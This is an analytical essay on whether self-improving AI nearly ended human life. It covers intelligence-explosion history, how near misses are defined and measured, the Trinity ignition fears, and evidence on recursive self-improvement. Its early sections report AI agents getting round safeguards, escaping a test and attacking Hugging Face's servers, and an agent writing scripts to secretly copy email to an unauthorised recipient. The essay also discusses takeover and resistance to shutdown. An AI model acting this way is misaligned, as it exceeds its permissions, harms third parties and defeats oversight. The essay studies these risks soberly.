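# The claim that self-improving AI nearly ended human life, and how near-miss claims are assessed

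## The claim that AI nearly ended human life

Since the 1950s, mathematicians and computer scientists have argued that a machine that could improve its own design might escape human control and, in the worst case, cause human extinction. For decades, they were arguing about a distant future. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on computers without step-by-step instruction) broke out of a security test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and datasets. Such incidents raise the question of how close humanity has already come to extinction. The boldest answer would be that unconstrained, self-improving AI could have ended all human life and came close to doing so.

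As of early December 2026, no such catastrophe has happened, and AI systems are still improving. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto in November that he saw no real evidence of a slowdown coming within four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). So nobody can yet say that humanity came through the arrival of powerful AI, and any claim made in the past tense can cover only the period so far.

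### Where the fear comes from

The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* recounts that Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from people, and that Norbert Wiener warned less than a decade later that machines would pursue their own objectives. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the mechanism in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He reasoned that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. The result might be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race". He thought the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

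*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the argument the form that most people now quote. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good argued that, since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Many later quotations omit this condition, although most of the fear depends on whether it is met. The paper opens with the statement that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", and was not mainly a warning.

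Good's word "unquestionably" is the weak spot, because a machine that can improve its design a little may find the next improvement harder, and the process could stall. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, started from Good's paragraph and treated this as an open problem about growth: how much intelligence does a system gain by using its intelligence to improve itself?

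Later writers also focused on the machine's goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that ability and goals are separate, so a system far cleverer than humans need not share their values, and that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and resist shutdown. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reached the bleakest conclusion, stated in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that developers grow these systems more than they craft them, and have very little ability to make them care about good things. Yudkowsky adds in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky* that people should not expect the first critical try to go well, because a system smart enough to be truly dangerous will differ in important ways from the weaker ones before it.

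If weak AI systems cannot kill everyone and strong ones leave no second chance, near misses may be unlikely. Someone could therefore believe everything in Yudkowsky and Soares's book and still expect to find no near miss in the historical record.

### The terms of the claim

"Self-improving" refers to recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same faster or better. People disagree about how fast this would happen. Cyprus Mail's *The artificial intelligence crash* (2026), a newspaper column, says it would take "mere seconds", whereas Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) wrote only that human-level AI would lead "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. At either speed, the process seems to lie in the future. AI already helps with parts of AI research, but people still direct the work, and the July agents were trying to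 pass a test, not to design their successors. Read strictly, then, the claim describes almost nothing that has happened. It is worth assessing only if "self-improving AI" is read more loosely, to mean the systems that companies have built on the way to self-improvement.

"Unconstrained" needs two further definitions. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. Loss of control is a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system. A United Nations scientific panel adopted similar wording in September, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Misalignment can occur without loss of control. In an episode that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, an agent wrote scripts that nobody had asked for, to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. It never ran them, and there was no loss of control.

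"Unconstrained" is also ambiguous, because a system may be unconstrained when its safeguards fail or when people have removed them. The July case involved some of both. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that were "operating under reduced safeguards" and then got around the remaining controls.

Ending "all human life" means killing everyone, which Vermeer argues in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* would be harder than many people assume. People who speak of AI "doom" often mean something else. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists extinction, the collapse of civilisation and humanity's loss of control over society as possible meanings. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals control Earth and that people who wanted to stop them could not. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but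 his definition would still apply if everyone lived.

An unrecoverable catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of power or population, such as a permanent takeover that leaves survivors. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on the risk from AI, similarly described existential risk as the risk of an event that could destroy the entire future and all the human species might do with it. Very large disasters can fall outside the definition. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might be capable of taking over the whole internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be terrible, but economies have recovered from losses on that scale.

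### "Could have" and "came close"

A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different, such as "if the brakes had failed, the bus would have hit the wall". Nobody can observe the alternative, so people defend the statement using what they know about brakes and buses. This gets harder the more the imagined case differs from what happened. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, writes that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. This is plausible, but it imagines the attack in a different place, and "much worse" still falls far short of the end of human life.

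A probability is a number from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 100 per cent) for how likely something is, given certain information. For a past event, this means how likely it was as things stood at the time. A man who drives home drunk and arrives unhurt still ran a real risk on the way. Any chance above zero, even one in a billion, is enough to say that something "could have" happened, but saying that it "came close" to happening requires a substantial chance.

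A conditional probability is the chance of one thing on the assumption that another is true. The usual notation is P(C | E), read as "the probability of C given E". Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers have a 1 in 5 chance of losing control of some system next year, and that if they do, catastrophe follows half the time. Then:

P(loss of control and catastrophe) = P(loss of control) × P(catastrophe | loss of control) = 1/5 × 1/2 = 1/10

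The conditional figure is five times the overall one, and a careless reader can easily confuse the two, as Christiano's own estimates show. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he put the risk of a takeover over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers go full speed ahead. In his Toronto lectures, Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he spoke of "something like a coin flip", but he was assuming that people build AI as quickly and as easily as they can. Quoting the coin flip without that assumption misreports his view. He also told the audience that every such number is subjective, because there is no model or set of past cases to derive one from.

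Whether a single event "came close" to catastrophe depends on the conditional probability of catastrophe, which is the chance that the event, once begun, leads to one. The figures known as "p(doom)" are instead forecasts about AI as a whole. Axios collects several, from the 99.99 per cent given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to the 10 to 20 per cent given by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who calls such numbers wild guesses. Even an accurate p(doom) would not show how close the July attack came to disaster.

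### Warnings and near-miss claims

Warning that AI may end human life is different from claiming that it nearly did, and a person can do one without the other. Soares, for example, expects superintelligent AI to replace humanity if companies build it on the present course. Yet some time before the July attack he said on Clearer Thinking that an AI trying to escape in the laboratory "definitely isn't close to succeeding", and after the attack he told the New York Times journalist whose article appeared as The Star's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), "We're not there yet, but that's the trajectory we're on". Conversely, an engineer could consistently think that the July attack nearly caused a catastrophe and that OpenAI has since fixed the problem so well that little danger remains.

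As of early December 2026, no prominent researcher, executive or official appears to have publicly claimed that self-improving AI nearly ended human life. Christiano has perhaps come nearest, saying that recent months had brought "roughly the things we might expect to see shortly before something really bad". The published summary of his lectures goes a little further. It describes the July attack as following almost the same arc as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over fully. But an attack may share many steps with a takeover and still have had no real chance of becoming one, if the missing steps were the decisive ones.

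The phrase "warning shot" is much more common. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, by one of the attack's independent investigators, uses it to describe the July events. A warning shot shows that a danger exists or is growing, whether or not disaster was close at the time, so people who use the phrase are not necessarily claiming a near miss.

### Three versions of the claim

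Someone who claims that AI nearly ended human life could mean any of three things. The incident version is that one particular event came close to unrecoverable catastrophe, for example: "In July 2026, OpenAI's agents came within a few steps of ending human life." Supporting it would require a record of what the agents did, an account of what stopped them, and evidence that they were able and inclined to take the remaining steps. Even showing that AI was responsible can be difficult. When outages hit Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and JPMorgan Chase in November, the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on an unnamed contact's suspicion that superintelligence was behind them. IBTimes UK reports that the causes were a network-capacity problem, a router installation and a software bug. Confusion of this sort could get worse. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine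 governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that Christiano expects a hostile system to create it on purpose.

The period version of the claim is that a whole stretch of AI development carried a high chance of unrecoverable catastrophe: "From 2023 to 2026 humanity ran a one-in-ten risk of extinction from AI and was lucky." This version doesn't require a single dramatic event, but supporting it would require estimates of what AI systems could do at each stage, how good the safeguards were, and how often things went wrong. The best current evidence on capabilities counts against it. According to The Korea Times, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review guided in part by more than 100 independent experts, found early signs of the relevant abilities in current systems, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control. The report came out in February, so its findings can't show whether this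 was still true in the second half of the year.

The period version may also become easier to defend with time. If Christiano's estimate of roughly 10 per cent is right and no takeover comes by November 2027, people can truthfully say that they lived through a year with a roughly one-in-ten risk of takeover. But a year without a takeover would hardly confirm his estimate, since that was the most likely outcome on his own figures.

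In the prevention version of the claim, self-improving AI would have ended human life if companies and governments had not held it back. A defender of this version has to show that events were heading for catastrophe and that a particular action changed their course. One candidate is Anthropic's decision to withhold its Claude Mythos models from general release, which The Star attributes to fear that they were too good at exploiting software vulnerabilities for cyberattacks. The decision plausibly prevented some break-ins. To support the prevention version, a defender would also need a credible path from wide release to human extinction, and some reason to think that nothing else, including the models' own limitations, would have blocked it.

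## What makes an event a near miss

For decades, safety officials have had to define near misses because they want staff to report them. Writers on workplace safety commonly attribute one definition to the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Under this definition, a near miss is an incident that caused no injury or damage but easily could have if the timing or position had been slightly different.

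A "slight" shift cannot be defined by a fixed distance or a fixed number of seconds. Suppose a hammer falls from a scaffold and lands a metre from a bricklayer. If he was standing under a steel canopy and the hammer landed on top of it, a shift of a metre would not have hurt him. If the hammer instead landed thirty metres from him, but on a path he crosses every few minutes, he was still lucky. "Slight" must therefore mean something like "a shift that could easily have happened", and "easily" still needs to be explained.

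A definition based on time and position also suits hammers and aircraft better than software. The outcome of an attack by AI agents might depend instead on an instruction, a password or an ability that the agents lacked. The US Forest Service defines a near miss more broadly, as a situation or incident that narrowly misses being an accident, in circumstances that indicate serious potential for substantial damage, injury or death. This wording can cover software, and it leaves out trivial cases such as a paper dart that just misses someone's head. But whoever fills in the form must still judge what counts as "narrowly" and "serious potential".

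### Hazards, precursors and false alarms

OSHA's field safety manual defines a hazard as any object, situation or behaviour with the potential to cause injury, illness or damage. It classes near misses as incidents, which are events. A wet staircase is a hazard all day, and a near miss happens when someone slips on it and catches the rail. The period version of the claim about AI covers several years of risk, so it is mostly a claim about a hazard.

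A precursor is an event that completes some of the steps in a known route to an accident. Some precursors are near misses, but many are not. For example, a burglar who climbs a bank's garden wall has completed the first step of a robbery, but if the vault is sound and he has only a screwdriver, the bank is not close to losing its money.

A warning shot need not be a near miss. If an AI agent tries to copy itself out of a simulated network that has no connection to the outside world, researchers learn something worrying from an event that could not have harmed anyone. A near miss can also go unnoticed, in which case it is not a warning shot.

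A false alarm is a signal of a danger that isn't present, such as the suspicion that superintelligence had caused November's outages. A false alarm can still cause a near miss if people might respond to it with force, as in several nuclear alerts during the Cold War.

Writers on extreme suffering use "near miss" in a different sense. Brian Tomasik, an essayist on how to reduce suffering, uses it for an AI whose aims almost match human values. Because people value conscious life, such a system might create vast numbers of conscious beings, but a small error in its aims could make their lives terrible. An AI with aims unrelated to human values might have less reason to create such beings. Tomasik's near miss is a disaster that happens because developers narrowly missed their target, while a near miss in the safety sense is a disaster that was narrowly avoided.

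### Barriers, possible worlds and probability

One way to measure how close an event came to disaster is to count the barriers that were left. A barrier is anything that stops events from leading to disaster, such as a safeguard, a human decision or a missing capability. An event that got past four of five barriers looks closer to disaster than one that got past two. Investigators like this measure because they can often get the count from a log or a witness statement.

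The trouble is that barriers differ in strength. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one event has a single barrier left, which fails one time in 1,000. Another event has two barriers left, each of which fails one time in 5, independently of the other. The chances of disaster are:

one strong barrier: 1/1,000

two weak barriers: 1/5 × 1/5 = 1/25

The second event has more barriers left but is 40 times as likely to end in disaster. The barrier count also depends on how finely the investigator divides the event into steps, since "the agent gained access to the server" might be one step or six.

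Philosophers have a different measure, developed to explain counterfactual statements. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis proposed that people test such a statement by considering possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. Some of these worlds resemble the actual world more than others. "If the brakes had failed, the bus would have hit the wall" is true, roughly, if the bus hits the wall in the brake-failure worlds most like ours. A disaster can likewise be said to have come close if it happens in a world very similar to the actual one.

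This seems to fail for the end of the world. A planet on which everyone is dead is so unlike ours that, by this standard, no extinction could ever have been close. Kit Fine raised a version of this problem in 1975, using the example of Richard Nixon pressing the nuclear button. A world in which he presses it and a wire fails is much more like ours than one in which missiles destroy civilisation. Yet most people would say that if he had pressed it, there would have been a nuclear war.

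Lewis replied in 1979 that a world is similar in the relevant sense if it matches ours exactly until shortly before the event, departs from it through some small change, and then follows the same laws of nature. How much it resembles ours after that counts for little or nothing. The measure can therefore be applied to extinction, because a world in which everyone has died can be close to ours if the change that led to it was small enough.

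Duncan Pritchard, another philosopher, applied the same idea to risk. In his account, a bad event is risky if little about the actual world would have to change for it to happen. His paper *Risk* (2015) describes two bombs, each hidden in a populated area. One explodes if a particular set of numbers comes up in the next lottery draw, at odds of fourteen million to one. The other explodes only if three absurd things all happen: the weakest horse wins the Grand National by an enormous distance, a tiny football club beats Manchester United by at least ten goals, and the Queen decides to say a sentence in Polish in her next speech. Pritchard stipulates that the odds are again fourteen million to one. He still thinks the lottery bomb is riskier, because only a few coloured balls would have to fall differently for it to explode.

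Many readers share the intuition, but it is unclear how they should act on it. If the odds are equal, then among many towns with lottery bombs and as many with the other kind, about the same number of each would blow up. A family choosing between the two kinds of town would have no reason to pay more for either, and an insurer would charge the same premium in both.

The family and the insurer are using the remaining measure, which is the probability of harm as things stood at the time. Unlike a count of barriers, it takes account of how strong each barrier was. It also lets people compare very different events and weigh the likelihood of harm against the size of the loss. Its weakness is that nobody can directly observe how probable harm was in a past event.

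### Where the measures disagree

Suppose a lottery computer picks one of a million six-digit numbers. A woman holds 384721, and the winning number is 384722. Five of her six digits match, but her chance of winning was one in a million, the same as that of a man who held 906153. By Pritchard's measure, both tickets were close to winning, since either could have won if the computer had picked a different number, and hers was no closer than his.

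This changes if the organisers draw the digits one at a time, from left to right. After five draws, all the woman's digits so far have matched, and her chance of winning has risen from one in a million to one in ten. For a few seconds she really is close. If her wrong digit had been the first, she would have been out at once, although her ticket would still have been one digit off. Closeness in probability therefore depends on how the process works and when the chance is assessed, and the final result may not show either.

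In Russian roulette, a player puts one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, holds the gun to his head and pulls the trigger. The spin makes all six positions equally likely, so he runs a one-in-six risk of being shot. Suppose he hears a click, opens the gun and finds the bullet in the next chamber. This feels like a much closer call than finding it on the far side of the cylinder, but the risk he ran was the same in both cases. The bullet's position would matter a great deal if he pulled the trigger again without spinning.

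A drunk driver who gets home unhurt may never have had a moment that felt close. Suppose he can hardly keep to his lane, but the roads happen to be empty that night. He never swerves around a cyclist or brakes at the last second, and no witness could name a moment when he nearly killed someone. If other people often use that road at that hour, he still ran a high risk compared with a sober driver, and he was as lucky as a man who barely missed a cyclist. Investigators who look only for dramatic moments will overlook cases like his.

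### Why some misses feel closer

In 1990 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Carol Varey published a study of what people mean by "almost". They distinguished two kinds of judgement about an outcome's chances: dispositions, which are based on what people knew beforehand, such as a racehorse's past form, and propensities, which are based on cues from the event itself, such as a two-length lead at the last fence. They argued that "almost" requires a strong propensity, so an outsider that led until the final stride almost won, but a favourite that trailed all the way round did not, however good its odds at the start.

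This explains why nobody says the drunk driver almost killed someone, since the journey offered no cues. It also suggests that people who hear that AI "almost" ended human life picture events visibly heading that way, which a claim about high background risk does not describe.

In *Simplicity Effects in the Experience of Near-Miss*, Dessalles (2011) discusses Kahneman and Varey's work and notes that people treat the closeness of a missed outcome as an objective fact, even though the outcome never occurred. His own experiments suggest that much of the feeling comes from something other than actual closeness. He showed 89 people pictures of lotteries in which a dot moved and then stopped outside the winning area, and asked them to rank how disappointed each loser would be. In one set, the dot moved along a strip of 48 cells, of which 16 were winners. Every player had the same one-in-three chance,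 but the rankings still varied. Participants thought it more infuriating to stop right beside the winning zone than further away. Distance didn't fully explain the rankings either, because two dots equally far from a winning cell could be ranked differently.

Dessalles explains part of the pattern by simplicity. A missed win hurts more, he argues, when it is easy to describe and when fate would have needed only a small nudge to bring it about. For a strip of length L and a dot that stops at distance δ from the nearest win, he estimates how unexpected the loss feels as at least:

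log₂(L/δ) − 1

The formula gives its answer in bits, and each bit is as surprising as correctly calling one coin toss. With 48 cells and a dot one cell short, the result is about 4.6 bits. At four cells short, it is about 2.6. If the dot stops one cell short at the end of the strip, where the nudge could go only one way, the result rises to 5.6 bits, or a chance of 1 in 48. Two players in three lose, but this loser feels as if something with a 1 in 48 chance has happened to him.

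Dessalles reports that the theory predicts the wrong order for some of the pictures, and he could not say how the sense of a narrow miss combines with the ordinary odds. He studied only missed wins, though he expects escapes from harm to work in the same way.

Two of his other experiments show how much the timing of events in a story affects people's reactions. In one, a man stops to tie his shoelace on the way to the station and misses his train by five seconds. Most participants said the story would be most emotional if he stopped 100 metres from the station, rather than 200 or 400, although the stop would delay him equally at any distance. In the other, 102 people compared skiers who had each broken a leg during a week's holiday. Nearly half found it more maddening to break a leg on the last run than in the middle of the week, although the last-run skier had lost almost none of his holiday.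 Similarly, an AI incident that one engineer halts at the last minute will probably feel closer to disaster than a year of weak safeguards, regardless of which carried the greater risk.

### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

These cases all involve a real danger, but the most famous near-miss story about the end of the world may not. In 1942 a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air. Nitrogen nuclei can release energy by fusing, and if the bomb's heat fused enough of them, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, described the episode to the journalist John Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to run the laboratory, was alarmed enough to travel to see his superior,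 Arthur Compton. Bethe worked on the problem and found ignition "just incredibly unlikely".

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, in 1946, the year after Trinity, the first bomb test. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) explains how it works. A nuclear fire can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. The air gains energy mainly when pairs of nitrogen nuclei fuse and break up into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, releasing up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV, a unit of energy on the scale of single nuclei). It loses energy when electrons in the hot gas give off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them.

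Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. The three physicists therefore based their estimate on the full geometrical size of the nuclei, which amounts to treating almost any direct hit as a fusion. They made a second calculation that allowed for the electrical repulsion between nuclei, which keeps slower ones apart. Then they compared the two rates:

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

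If the factor is above 1, the fire goes out. They found it above 1 at every temperature, though it shrank as the temperature rose. Its lowest value was about 1.6, just beyond a temperature of 10 MeV, according to the report's abstract, which Today I Found Out reprints in *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*

The thin margin of 1.6 applies at 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees, a temperature that the bomb could not produce. Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of bomb-heated air at a few million degrees, more than ten thousand times too cold for the margin to matter. Konopinski and his colleagues added that, even if a far larger bomb could heat enough air to 10 MeV, the X-rays would collide with hot electrons on their way out and carry off still more energy. The 1.6 therefore doesn't measure the probability of disaster or how close the Trinity test came to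 it.

The report ended more cautiously. As the physicist Adrian Kent points out in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), it allowed for a distant chance that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, and called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. That work came in the early 1950s, when Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure these reactions, without telling the young experimenters why anyone wanted the results. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the measurements showed that fusion was less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed.

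In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, asked what it would take to ignite the Earth. They found no way to ignite the atmosphere. The oceans would burn only if they contained twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they do and someone set off a bomb of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba, released about 50 megatons. On Lewis's and Pritchard's measure, a world where the oceans ignite is very far from this one, and a world where the atmosphere ignites is further still.

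### "Three in a million"

Popular versions of the story usually include a number. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote in *The American Weekly*, a newspaper supplement, that Compton had told her he would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the Earth had proved greater than about three in a million. "Calculation proved the figures slightly less", she added. The passage appears in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Horace Dudley, a radiation physicist, revived the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975. Horgan's retelling gives it as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure.

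It is uncertain whether Compton said it. Kent thinks he probably did, because he would have had good reason to correct such a damaging statement and apparently never tried. Bethe thought Buck had misunderstood Compton. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the science writer Philip Ball notes that many of Compton's remarks in Buck's article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place.

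The evidence against the number itself is much clearer. Kent found no estimate of risk in LA-602, and no results from which anyone could derive one. In a published reply to Dudley, Bethe wrote, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." When Kent later asked him about the figure, through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe called it "far, far too large" and suggested that Compton had made it up off the top of his head.

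If Bethe was right, there was no near miss in July 1945, though it felt like one to some people who were there. James Conant, a senior administrator of the bomb project, saw a flash so much longer and brighter than he expected that he thought for a moment the atmosphere had caught fire. His fright was not evidence of how close the danger was.

The absence of a near miss also doesn't settle whether the scientists behaved well. A man who plays Russian roulette with a revolver that, unknown to him, is empty is acting foolishly even though he is in no danger. Someone who approves a test while believing that it has a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is in a similar position. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that chance amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who would have lived later.

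The physicists who had seen the calculations were in a better position. Bethe told Horgan that before the test he was completely certain that ignition would not happen, and worried only that the bomb might fizzle. But Wiescher and Langanke write that ignition "could not be deemed impossible" at the time, because no experimental data existed on the relevant reactions. Teller told Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the first test had been riskier than a later hydrogen bomb would be, because the earlier conclusions had depended on longer extrapolations from known facts.

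Bethe seems to have the stronger argument, though not by as much as he claimed. The physicists did not need to know how readily nitrogen fuses if they could show that even an exaggerated rate was too low. But that argument covers only the reactions somebody had thought of. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that a risk estimate is only as reliable as the argument that produced it. Compton, who on Bethe's account had never seen the calculations, had the weakest grounds for confidence. If he did help to approve the test on a guess of three in a million, he was reckless, even though the physics meant that no disaster followed.

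### A working definition

From here on, a near miss is an event that did no serious harm but had a real chance of doing so, given the circumstances at the time. How near it came depends on how probable the harm was. For claims about the end of human life, "serious harm" means unrecoverable catastrophe. The July attack on Hugging Face did some damage, so it was an accident under a strict reading of the workplace definition, but it could still have been a near miss for something far worse.

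"How things stood" needs care, because if it includes every fact, no chance of a different outcome remains. Once the cylinder in Russian roulette has stopped spinning, the bullet is either in line with the barrel or it isn't. The sensible approach is to hold the lasting features of the situation fixed and let the accidental ones vary. In Russian roulette, the number of bullets stays fixed and the spin varies. At the Trinity test, the laws of physics and the size of the bomb stay fixed, and no variation in the weather or the wiring would have ignited the atmosphere. In an AI incident, the fixed features include what the system was able and inclined to do and which safeguards were working. The accidental ones might include which weakness it found first and when an engineer checked the logs. Some cases will be arguable, such as a safeguard that staff switched on only the week before.

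On this definition, an event can be a near miss even if nobody noticed the danger, but not if a catastrophe was impossible, however frightened people were at the time. Assessors today may not know whether a catastrophe was possible, and if so they should say so. Suppose a researcher is 90 per cent sure that an AI system lacked the ability to cause a catastrophe, and thinks that with the ability it would have had an even chance of doing so. She believes that the event probably carried no risk of catastrophe but may have carried a 50 per cent risk. Multiplying the remaining 10 per cent by one half gives 5 per cent, but she doesn't believe that the event carried that level of risk. Further research into the system's abilities could tell her whether the risk was zero or 50 per cent.

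The definition also requires a starting point, because a chance that was tiny when an event began may be large by its worst moment, as with the lottery ticket after five correct digits. The conditional probability of catastrophe is measured from when the event began, so anyone who quotes one should say when that was. If the starting point is always the worst moment, too many events will count as near misses.

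No exact figure separates a real chance from a remote one. Most people would probably say that humanity came close to extinction if the chance was one in ten, but not if it was one in a billion. A one-in-a-thousand chance would be an appalling risk to run with every human life, but "came close" would be a strange way to describe it. For chances in this middle range, stating the figure is more useful than arguing over the label.

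The other two measures are still useful as evidence. Nobody can observe the probability of a past catastrophe, but investigators can often find out which barriers failed and how little would have had to change for the next one to fail too. Both findings should raise or lower an estimate of the risk. But if the system could not have passed the last barrier on any attempt, it had no real chance of causing the catastrophe, however many earlier barriers it had broken through.

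## The argument, premise by premise

Since nobody prominent has made the full claim, its defenders have left no argument to examine. One would need something like these five premises:

1. Recursive self-improvement was under way or within reach.
2. Left unconstrained, it would have produced systems able to overpower human institutions.
3. Those systems would have been misaligned.
4. The result would have been extinction or a permanent loss of control.
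5. What prevented this was fragile.

If all five premises are true of the same period, unrecoverable catastrophe was close. Self-improvement in 2026 would not support the claim if AI could not have managed without people until 2036.

### Was AI improving itself?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to separate several things people mean by "recursive self-improvement". The weakest is a feedback loop, in which a system's output today helps to build a better system tomorrow. Such loops are not new, since better computer chips have long run better chip-design software. A stronger condition is that AI can make technical improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, for the same money. A still stronger condition is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems speed up progress in AI even if nobody adds researchers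 or computing power. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI could match human researchers without setting off this acceleration, for instance if some input that AI cannot supply runs short.

Plenty of evidence points to a strong feedback loop. Anthropic rates its research work on a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works alone. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 more than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, meaning that AI did at least large chunks of it under close human direction. At level 4, as Anthropic describes it, its model Claude leads the work and people supervise only at a high level. Claude led under 1 per cent of the work in February and 26 per cent in August, although Anthropic notes that its own models did the rating. By November, Claude was writing more than 90 per cent of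 the code the company added to its codebase.

On 6 September, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the company's research priorities.

These figures measure how much work AI does, and a company can do far more work without making much more progress. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in spring 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, wrote a post about what this implies for the speed of research. One reader explained in a comment why the speedup might be modest. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every piece of research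 needs both in fixed amounts. If coding took no time, they could spend all their time on the other work, and would finish only twice as much research. An eightfold rise in code would then include a lot of code that didn't contribute to finished research.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the loop would have to be to sustain itself. They scored models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. In their data, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. Past trends suggest that research effort has to double along with efficiency just to keep progress at the same pace. So the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points of better AI at least double the amount of research that gets done. In the paper's terms:

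return to research × extra research per point × points per unit of efficiency > 1

1 × ε × 6.5 > 1, so ε > 0.15

One extra point must therefore make research at least 15 per cent more productive. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose by 16 points. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. That comes to 9 per cent a point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. At 15 per cent a point, they would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

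A defender can reply that 9 per cent is an average. During that period AI went from being little help to writing most of the code, so the latest points may have been worth much more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the return is probably rising. So does *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. It says that gains from automation had not reached the threshold for an explosion but that newer systems were probably approaching it. It cites an earlier version of the Cunningham paper for this, so it is not independent confirmation.

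The most recent evidence is mixed. Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Pistillo and colleagues report that in November METR found Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought AI had probably contributed, which leaves open how much of the increase came from more computing power or more staff. Also in November, Anthropic told American securities regulators that it might soon meet its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

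Outsiders must rely mostly on the companies' own accounts, and some of those are poor. METR (2026) reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. Earlier METR research had found that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately, which is a reason to distrust the fourfold figure as well.

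Premise 1 is therefore true but unremarkable if it refers to a feedback loop, and unsupported if it means that self-sustaining acceleration had begun. The phrase "within reach" is easier to defend if it means within a few years. But if the process was still a few years away in 2026, that is mainly a reason to worry about 2028 or 2029.

### Could it have overpowered human institutions?

Chan and colleagues calculate how fast AI might improve once it could do all the research itself. They let A stand for the quality of AI software, and assume that the number of automated researchers, or their effective number, grows in proportion to A. Ignoring any shortage of computing power or data, this gives:

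growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

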